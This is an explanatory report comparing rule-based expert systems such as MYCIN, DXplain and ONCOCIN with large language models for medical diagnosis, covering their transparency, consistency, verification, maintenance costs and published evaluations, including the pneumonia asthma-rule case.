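# Rule-based expert systems or large language models for medical diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions

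## The question and the two kinds of system

Rule-based expert systems and large language models are two kinds of computer program that can propose a diagnosis, or reach some other decision, from the facts of a case. A rule-based expert system applies human-written IF-THEN rules to those facts. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces its answer one piece of text at a time. Both can serve as clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, suggestions or ranked diagnoses for a particular patient. Both also have uses in industry and law. People disagree about which kind to trust when a mistake could do serious harm. Some would leave such decisions to systems whose rules people can read and check, and whose behavior they can predict. Others reply that those systems miss too much, cost too much to maintain and have rarely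 improved results in practice.

### One patient, two programs

An invented emergency department note reads, "61M, high BP. Chest pain through to back, on and off 3 wks. Denies fever. BP 172/94 R arm, 138/86 L arm." A doctor would worry about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, although three weeks is a long time to have had one.

Before a rule-based program can use the note, a person or another program must turn it into coded findings from a fixed list: chest pain, present; pain radiating to the back, present; duration, three weeks; fever, absent; difference in systolic pressure between the arms, 34. The program then compares these facts with its rules. One rule might read: IF the pain radiates to the back AND the arm pressures differ by more than 20, THEN suspect aortic dissection and request a CT scan. Both conditions hold, so the program adds the conclusion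 to its facts, looks for other rules that now apply, and stops when there are none. It can also print a trace, which lists the rules it applied and the findings that satisfied them. A cardiologist who thinks 20 is the wrong threshold can find that rule and change it. MYCIN, which *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* calls the first prominent computer-based clinical consultation system, used hand-written rules about infections.

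An LLM takes the note as typed. The software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns these into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use constants, often billions of them, set during training. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Picking a token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one; at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely. UKTN's *LLMs are impressive but unreliable, we need AI built on expert knowledge* compares an LLM to a very powerful predictive text program, which fairly describes the repeated prediction but leaves out most of the calculation behind each token.

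Either program can return a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. However, the LLM contains no line about arm pressures that the cardiologist can edit. It will give reasons on request, and many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but all of that text comes from the same loop that produces the diagnosis. The reasons may be medically sound without being a faithful explanation, which is a stated reason that reflects what actually produced the output.

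### Four properties that come apart

Much of the dispute depends on four terms. Analysability is how well a person can find out, by inspecting a system, why it gives an output and what it would do in other cases. Predictability is how well a person can know in advance what a system will do with a new input, including whether the same input always gives the same output. Verification means showing by proof, exhaustive checking or testing that a system meets a stated requirement. Coverage is the share of cases, including rare ones, for which a system can give a correct or useful answer.

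The first three properties do not separate readable systems cleanly from LLMs. Repeatability, for example, varies among LLMs. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 14 commercial LLM deployments the same 70 requests, each asking whether a manufacturer's documents met some requirement. Each deployment received every request five times a day on two days. Twelve changed their verdict on at least one request, and the other two never did. In one case, a model answered "Satisfied" on one run, "Not satisfied" on the next, and "Cannot determine" on the other three runs that day.

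Sampling is only part of the reason. One of Suzuki's models ran at temperature 0 and still changed its verdict on four of the 70 requests through one provider's service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, which changes the order of the additions, and the tiny difference occasionally changes which token the model chooses. The company's engineers asked one open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were identical.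 Suzuki served an open model the same way and got the same output all 700 times over the two days, though this made the model no easier to interpret.

Repeating a request word for word is also a weak test of predictability, because doctors word their notes differently. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions and kept only the rewordings that passed a check for unchanged meaning. Of the 16 open models they tested, the ones with extra medical training were not reliably more consistent than the general ones, and a model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answer would stay the same after rewording.

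Consistent answers can still be wrong. Among the small open models in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5% depending on the question set. A stable average can also hide changes in individual cases, which matter to a patient whose case is run only once. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4, now an old model, the same 201 cases five times. Its top-10 accuracy stayed between 69% and 72%. (Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list.) Yet between the first run and the fifth, the correct diagnosis moved up the list in 63 cases and down in 56.

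Readable systems have the opposite problem. DXplain, a diagnostic program from Massachusetts General Hospital, was given a case much like the invented one above, an aortic dissection with three weeks of chest pain. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, report that the correct diagnosis was not in the program's top 25 because its entry for aortic dissection counted a long history too heavily against that diagnosis. The developers could identify the exact weight at fault, but only after the program had missed the diagnosis.

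Verifying a curated system is harder than it sounds. If a set of rules uses ten yes-or-no findings, a tester can check all 1,024 possible combinations. But DXplain's vocabulary has more than 6,100 findings, which would make more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations even if each finding could only be present or absent. Its makers therefore have to test it on samples of cases, much as the makers of an LLM do, although unlike them they can also read the system's entries.

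### From rules to language models

Many programs called "expert systems" belong to a wider class, knowledge-based diagnostic systems. These are curated systems that match findings to stored disease profiles by a fixed procedure, with or without IF-THEN rules. DXplain belongs to this class but is not strictly rule-based. The three medical programs discussed most often in this report all fall between pure rule-based systems and LLMs.

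DXplain is the closest of them to the rules end. For each pairing of a disease with a finding, its makers, the MGH Laboratory of Computer Science, store one number for how often the finding occurs in the disease and another for how strongly it suggests the disease. Edward Hoffer, one of the program's architects, called the second number the finding's "Evoking Strength" in an interview with Proto (2015). Each finding also has an importance from 1 to 5, and each disease has a rough prevalence and a rating for the harm of overlooking it. The program combines these by what the laboratory calls "a modified form of Bayesian logic". A doctor can click on any diagnosis to see which findings support it, but cannot find a single line that decided the ranking, because the ranking depends on many weights.

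A full probability model replaces such ratings with actual probabilities. In its simplest form it scores a disease D, given findings f₁ to fₙ, as

P(D | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D)

that is, how common the disease is, multiplied by how often each finding occurs in people who have it. The formula assumes that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is fixed, which real symptoms often are not. More elaborate models, called Bayesian networks, drop part of that assumption. Infermedica, a company that sells symptom-checking software, describes a Bayesian engine covering more than 3,000 conditions in Infermedica's *Our technology*.

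Isabel Pro, a commercial product, is harder to classify. Joseph Britto, who co-founded the company behind it, explained in PSNet's *In Conversation with...Joseph Britto, MD* (2007) that the team built a tree of about 10,000 diseases, attached close to 100,000 documents from textbooks and journals, and used statistical text matching, rather than hand-written medical rules, to find the diseases whose documents best fit the doctor's words. Some parts were still written by hand: a list of synonyms, and adjustments for age, sex, pregnancy and region, so that "fever and rash" brings up measles in India and Rocky Mountain spotted fever in North America. According to Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel DDx FAQs*, the system ranks diseases by degree of match and leaves the clinician to judge their probability. Isabel Pro returns the same list for the same input, as Bridges and colleagues note. But *Evaluation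 of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, whose authors include the developers of another diagnostic program, calls it a "black box" for the user, who cannot review its thesauri even though they are curated.

Exomiser, a program laboratories use for rare genetic diseases, relies partly on curated knowledge and partly on learning from data. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The user enters the patient's abnormalities as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of over 13,000 entries, usually along with the patient's DNA variants. One score measures how closely the abnormalities resemble curated profiles of human diseases and of mice and zebrafish with changes in the same gene. A second score measures how rare each variant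 is and how damaging it looks. A statistical formula, fitted to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless variants, combines the two scores.

Exomiser also contains at least one plain IF-THEN rule, which halves the first score if the patient's pattern of inheritance conflicts with the one on record for the disease. For a patient with Stickler syndrome, that rule cut the score from 0.755 to 0.378 and helped push the correct answer down to 39th place. One reference database listed only dominant inheritance for the gene, and the rule did not use another that also listed the recessive form. Cipriani and colleagues could reconstruct all of this from the program's output. No comparable reconstruction is available when an LLM ranks the right disease 39th, because nobody entered its medical knowledge as separate items.

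### The case for rules

In their 2014 handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out the two main demands on decision-making systems. The first is that they be "transparent to inspection". Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose software isn't given applicants' race but still rejects black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. The second demand is that the systems be "predictable to those they govern", as the law is meant to be. Judges follow precedent even where a better rule might be available, because people need to know how a court will read a contract before they sign it.

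The argument for rules adds some steps to these:

1. When a decision can cost someone their health, money or liberty, the people who check it must be able to find out why it came out as it did.
2. The people it governs must be able to know in advance how it will treat cases like theirs.
3. A system that applies written rules by a fixed procedure can meet both demands, and its owners can verify much of its behaviour before anyone relies on it.
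4. An LLM meets neither. It contains no rules to read, its answers can change with the run or the wording, and its stated reasons may not be faithful.
5. Whatever accuracy people give up by choosing rules is small, or worth the price.
6. So people should leave high-stakes decisions to systems with readable rules.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky supply the first two premises and part of the third. They wrote before LLMs and do not draw the conclusion. They also worry that officials could escape blame by citing an expert system's impartial verdict, a drawback of rules that the argument leaves out. The fifth premise is a factual claim, and its best-known defender is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

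### The case against

Other people start from the patient who gets the wrong diagnosis:

1. Wrong and missed diagnoses do harm whether or not anyone can read the reasons for them, so the test of a system is how its results compare with what would happen without it.
2. On that test LLMs already do better than ordinary practice in some settings.
3. A curated system cannot suggest a disease, or use a finding, that nobody has entered, while an LLM draws on far more text than any team could encode.
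4. Cases arrive as free text, and busy clinicians will not retype them in a special vocabulary.
5. Experts must keep a curated system up to date by hand for as long as it is in use, at a cost that makes gaps and stale entries normal.
6. Engineers can measure and reduce the unpredictability of LLMs, and the fair comparison is with doctors, who also vary.
7. So where an LLM gets better results, refusing it for want of readable rules does more harm than good.

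Recent evidence for the second premise comes from a public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) collected 539 inpatient records, with scans and laboratory results, and had specialist panels settle the diagnosis in 300 of them. All ten LLMs scored higher on average than the diagnoses recorded on the wards, and one that scored within 5% of the best cost about two US cents a case. Three other LLMs, calibrated against the specialists, did the scoring, and the researchers chose over half of the 300 cases because the wards and the models disagreed. The researchers remain concerned about occasional dangerous recommendations, which average scores do not show.

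The more diseases a curated system covers, the more work it takes to maintain. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, put the number of known rare diseases at over 10,000, and someone has to write and revise a profile for each one the system is meant to recognise. DXplain's profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, lacked a finding that one of Feldman's patients had. Infermedica says physicians have spent more than 160,000 hours on its product, or roughly 90 years of full-time work for one person.

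Data entry has been a complaint for decades. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) wrote that the older expert systems often needed more than 15 minutes of data entry per case. Software can code notes automatically, but clinicians abbreviate, misspell and describe the same symptom in many ways, as *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* points out. The developers of Isabel chose free text for speed, which made its suggestions less predictable. In the Ramnarayan study, different doctors summarised the same case differently and so got different suggestions.

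The sixth premise's comparison with doctors also has some support. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs and physicians rated preventive measures for two patients, assuming either a long or a short visit. The median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.40 to 0.55 for the LLMs and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. The LLMs' ratings therefore agreed more closely, though that does not make them right.

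Bostrom and Yudkowsky also provide an example that opponents of rules can use. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. It was enough that they had good grounds for confidence that its moves would tend to win. Opponents of rules can say the same of a diagnostic program that outperforms its makers. Defenders can answer that chess has an agreed definition of winning and a result within hours, whereas a missed dissection may be discovered only at autopsy, or never.

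Both arguments treat the choice as one or the other. A hybrid system uses a language model for one part of the work, such as reading the notes, and explicit rules for another, such as deciding. Feldman and colleagues have done preliminary work on a hybrid in which an LLM extracts the findings from a doctor's prose and translates them into DXplain's vocabulary. People can still read how such a system ranks diagnoses, but if the LLM misread "denies fever", the error would enter the ranking as a fact.

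## MYCIN: diagnosis by hand-written rules

MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, is a rule-based expert system in the strict sense, although its rules carry weights. It recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. Doctors often have to start treating such patients a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism, so MYCIN had to work from partial evidence and choose drugs that would cover all the likely organisms.

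### Working backwards from a question

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule in both computer code and English. The rule is roughly: IF the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test) AND rod-shaped AND grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978.

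MYCIN mostly worked by backward chaining. It started with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and collected every rule whose conclusion was relevant to that goal, whereas the invented program that flagged a possible aortic dissection started with the facts and looked for rules that applied to them. If a rule needed a fact that MYCIN lacked, finding that fact became a new goal with rules of its own. When no rule could supply the fact, MYCIN asked the doctor, and if the doctor didn't know, it skipped the rule.

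MYCIN could explain why it asked a question because every question served a goal. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that it has established that the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, rule 37 would add evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY brings up the next goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that uses the family to do it. The doctor can also type HOW to learn where a fact came from. MYCIN cites rule 27 for the organism's use of oxygen and answers "You said so" for the Gram stain, with the number of the question.

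These explanations are faithful because the program takes them from a record it keeps, as it runs, of the goals it set and the rules it tried, including rules that failed. In one of van Melle's examples, a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus and learns that the relevant rule required a round organism, but this organism wasn't round.

MYCIN could accurately report the steps it took, but it could not justify them medically. As *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out, WHY meant only "which rule needs this fact, and what is that rule for?" A doctor could not use it to find out why rule 37 was true. The rule format did not even distinguish a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness) from a definition (all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods) or a correlation (meningococcal outbreaks go with crowded housing), to use examples from *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing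 chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book. The team had expected the rules to be good enough for teaching students, but found that they were not. It also decided against publishing them as a service to doctors, because they left out causes and mixed key factors with background ones. The chapter says of the rules, "They are not readable as text, nor were they intended to be." This is a problem for anyone who defends such systems on the ground that people can read the rules, because a doctor could read any one of MYCIN's rules in a few seconds but would find it much harder to understand what the rule contributed.

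### The arithmetic of certainty

A rule's strength is its certainty factor, a number from −1 (the evidence disproves the conclusion) to 1 (the evidence proves it). MYCIN also attached certainty factors to facts. Suppose a rule of strength 0.7 concludes that an organism is *E. coli* if it is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, and those two facts have certainty factors of 0.9 and 0.8.

1. The program takes the weaker of the two premises, so the whole IF part stands at 0.8.
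2. It multiplies this by the strength of the rule: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
3. A second rule, using other findings, also supports *E. coli* and is worth 0.4. The program applies it to the doubt that remains, which is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, and gets 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

The result does not depend on the order of the rules. Shortliffe also describes a cut-off in *Details of the Consultation System*. MYCIN treats a premise with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as false, which spares the doctor questions about very weak possibilities.

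It is tempting to read 0.736 as a 74% chance of *E. coli*. But a certainty factor is meant to measure how far the evidence changes belief, and the final probability also depends on how likely the organism was beforehand. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised the scheme, originally defined the certainty factor of a hypothesis h given supporting evidence e as

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

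that is, the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For evidence against h, they divided by P(h) instead. In his 1985 paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, the computer scientist David Heckerman showed what goes wrong. Start with a probability of 0.4 and apply favourable evidence of 0.7, which gives 0.82, then unfavourable evidence of −0.5, which gives 0.41. Apply the same two pieces of evidence in the opposite order and the answer is 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula avoids this, but only because it does not follow from the definition.

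Heckerman then found a definition that does fit the formula for combining rules. It uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In Heckerman's later survey, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, favourable evidence has

CF = 1 − 1/λ

On this reading, certainty factors of 0.56 and 0.4 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.27 and 1.67. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent findings, which gives 3.79, and 1 − 1/3.79 is again 0.736. With this same certainty factor, an organism that had a 1% chance beforehand would now have a chance of about 4%, and one that had a 50% chance would now be at 79%.

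The match with Bayes' theorem holds only if the findings are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The simple probability model in the previous section assumes independence only within each disease. MYCIN's formula also requires it when the organism is not *E. coli*. That case covers many organisms, so learning one finding changes which of them is likely, and therefore the chance of the next finding. Heckerman concludes that the condition is "essentially impossible to satisfy" with more than two possible diagnoses. Taking the weaker of two premises also violates the independence assumption.

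In practice, the program can count the same evidence twice. If the second rule in the example used the first rule's evidence under another name, belief should stay at 0.56, but the program would still raise it to 0.736. Heckerman compares this to hearing from radio, television and a newspaper that thousands died at Chernobyl, and then learning that all three relied on the same telephone interview.

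Another of Heckerman's examples challenges the idea that each rule can stand alone. A man hears that his burglar alarm is ringing, and by one rule, this is evidence of a burglary. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He is now more confident that the alarm rang but less confident that there was a burglar. The rule, however, can only raise the belief in a burglary when the belief in the alarm rises. Handling every such case correctly would require a rule for each combination of observations.

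The MYCIN team conceded much of this. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "flawed", and says that enough weak evidence would push every hypothesis to 0.99. Twenty fully satisfied rules of strength 0.2 are enough. The team defended certainty factors on practical grounds, arguing that experts used only four or five levels of strength, that small changes in the numbers rarely mattered, and that the program needed only to separate the organisms worth treating from the rest. This defence is reasonable for choosing a drug that covers several organisms at once, but much weaker for ranking diseases. Shortliffe later joined Heckerman in recommending Bayesian networks, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

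### Ten cases of meningitis

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, JAMA, 1979) reports the best test of MYCIN's advice, a blinded comparison with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as the tenth prescription for that case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

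| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
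| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, the result supports only the claim that its prescriptions were about as good as the specialists'. Its score of 65% also makes it look worse than it was, because the judges disagreed with each other. In one of MYCIN's three failures, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four wanted to add a second drug. MYCIN also prescribed few drugs. The doctors treating the patients also covered every organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and Yu and colleagues judged that one or none would have been enough in six of those.

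The comparison started from finished case summaries, so it did not test the work of gathering the information in them, and MYCIN was never tested on that work. The team planned a trial on the wards but never ran it, and retired the infection rules in 1978, the year before the JAMA paper appeared. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. For each consultation, a doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building, and could not enter an important fact before the program asked for it. Most doctors would rather phone a specialist. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered too few infections to justify buying one. Funding for the medical side ran out after three years, and the doctors at the team's teaching hospital did not particularly want the help. None of these reasons concerns the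 quality of the advice. The team had assumed that a demonstrated need and a program that performed well would be enough, and later called that belief "naive".

### Checking rules for gaps and contradictions

The Stanford group's next large medical program, ONCOCIN, advised on drug doses for cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. It had no certainty factors. Each rule either applied or did not, and the first one that applied set the dose. This made a kind of checking possible that MYCIN's weighted evidence does not allow so directly, and Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), describe a program that did it. The program gathers all the rules that set one value in one situation, lists every combination of their conditions, and looks for combinations with no rule or with too many. For the dose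 of the drug Cytoxan in one chemotherapy regimen, its table comes to this:

| Blood counts good enough for a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after major radiation? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82 | No problem |
| Yes | No | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
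| No | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667, same dose | Duplicate |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 69 and 600, different doses | Conflict |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

(Rule 76 also matches the other two rows with good blood counts, but as a default it gives way to rules 80 and 82.)

The conflict between rules 600 and 69 could have hurt patients whose blood counts were too low for a full dose. Rule 600 gives the smaller of 250 milligrams per square metre and the previous dose. Rule 69 starts from the same figure and then reduces it because of the low counts. The patient's dose would depend on which rule the program tried first. The duplicate rule is harmless until someone edits one copy and forgets the other, though in a system like MYCIN it would make the program count the same evidence twice.

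The checker found real omissions while the team was building ONCOCIN, including rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also raised false alarms. As Suwa and colleagues note in a later version of the paper, a program that checks for a rule for every combination of conditions will flag impossible ones, such as pregnant men, so an expert still has to review the list. Later checkers looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes one called CHECK, which also finds circular rules and conditions that can never be met.

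Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, and a condition with four possible values quadruples it. MYCIN used 65 clinical attributes in 1975, and if each had only two values, there would be about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by splitting the rules into groups that don't affect each other's results. Two groups of ten conditions need 2,048 rows in total, while one group of 20 needs 1,048,576. The method works best when decisions divide into small independent parts, which diagnosis often does not, because one finding can be relevant to dozens of diseases.

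Even a table with no gaps or conflicts can be medically wrong. If someone typed 2,500 milligrams instead of 250 in rule 80, no row in the table would change. A missing condition is even harder to notice, because the checker takes its columns from the rules. If the right dose also depended on the patient's kidneys but no rule mentioned kidneys, the table would have no column for them and the checker would report no gap. The checker also doesn't test the facts that users enter. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that MYCIN's conclusions can't be proved correct because its rules are rules of thumb, and it points to blinded comparisons with experts as the alternative.

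### What the rules cost

Writing the rules was slow. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". A specialist explained how to reason about an infection, a programmer (a "knowledge engineer") turned the explanation into rules, and the two ran cases and corrected the errors. The team tried to replace the programmer with editing software that specialists could use themselves, but largely failed. It also considered having a program read journal articles, but decided that simplifying the articles for the program would take as much thought as writing the rules by hand. The team had no method for reaching a consensus when specialists disagreed, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules coherent.

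After several years of work, MYCIN had nearly 500 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. It listed 120 organisms as possible causes of infection, but its rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence. The work on MYCIN and related programs produced six doctoral theses and took at least as much effort again from other people. Infermedica's figures for its larger, probability-based symptom checker imply roughly 50 physician hours per condition.

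Some rules were harder to change than intended because their strengths made sense only alongside those of other rules, even though each rule was supposed to be a separate piece of knowledge. For example, two rules that each gave evidence of 0.1 for streptococcus would together reach 0.19, just under the cut-off of 0.2, and rule writers sometimes chose strengths with that cut-off in mind. Later raising either strength to 0.12 would have put streptococcus on the list of organisms to consider. Some members of the team came to think that anyone writing a new rule should first look up the existing rules with similar evidence or conclusions, which takes longer as the collection grows.

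The rules also went out of date. MYCIN had an advantage in the 1979 comparison partly because its rules were current. In one case it could draw on a recommendation to combine a low dose of the antifungal drug amphotericin B with another drug, flucytosine, which had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. By the time JAMA published the result, nobody was adding new treatments to the rules.

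## The pneumonia risk model: what readable rules reveal

When a program learns its rules from patient records, no specialist has vouched for each one, as was done for MYCIN, but people can read the rules to find out what the program has learned. The best-known example is from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable.

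### Eight models and one set of patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients died. Each record held 46 facts, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings, and a neural network with about 600 weights, far fewer than an LLM has.

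Another of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the training records for IF-THEN rules that fit them. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two of its rules: IF the patient is under 23 AND the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, THEN the risk is low; IF systolic blood pressure is below 60, THEN the risk is high. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction. It classified the patient as high risk if the totals tied or no rule matched.

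A second program then chose a subset of the rules based on how much worse it is to label a patient who will die "low risk" than to label a survivor "high risk". When the two errors counted equally, the chosen rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but they labelled 422 of the 451 who died as low risk. When the first error counted as 30 times worse, the chosen rules labelled 35% of patients as low risk. Of those 1,521 patients, 15 (1%) died, which was about the rate the project's doctors had asked for.

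Since overall accuracy was so misleading, the 1997 comparison measured how many of the patients each model expected to survive had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. At every level from 10% to 60%, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, but even a one-point difference is large when the rates themselves are around 1%. The test set was too small to rank the models. Cooper and colleagues calculated that telling logistic regression apart from one of the others would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison. The network's lead over the rules came closest to statistical significance at the 20% level, where the P value was 0.06.

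### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described the rule two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away.

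The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could fix this by changing one weight.

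The project's papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not report the asthma rule or the decision not to use the network, so the story depends on a participant's later account. The 1997 paper does state the assumption that the rule undermines, which is that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home.

Caruana and colleagues use AUC to measure how much accuracy the team gave up. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The paper reports 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

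The larger gap appears to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 other patients and counted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. More data should not make a model worse, and the researchers suspected that the cause was how the regression's variables had been selected. The wide margin is therefore probably due more to one poorly fitted regression than to accuracy lost by using a readable model.

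The 2005 paper still favoured the network. At one setting, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. From this the researchers estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. But the estimate assumes that the 132 of the 394 who had been treated in hospital would have done equally well at home, which could be badly wrong for patients like those with asthma.

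### A readable model with nothing to give up

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. It predicts the log-odds of death, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data, and anyone can view it as a graph. Each g covers a pair of findings and appears as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and ten pairs. A doctor who disagrees with a graph can redraw it or set it to zero.

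| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, deaths among 14,199 inpatients | AUC, dire outcomes among 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Learned rules | Yes | not given | 0.851 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | not tested |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | not tested |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | not tested |
| Best neural network | No | about 0.86 | 0.863 |

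(The network's figure for the inpatients is only the stated gain of about 0.02 added to the score for logistic regression.)

The additive model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models of its own but had not noticed either of these two patterns. The heart rate graph also revealed a problem with the data. The graph was featureless between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database had recorded every rate in that range as zero.

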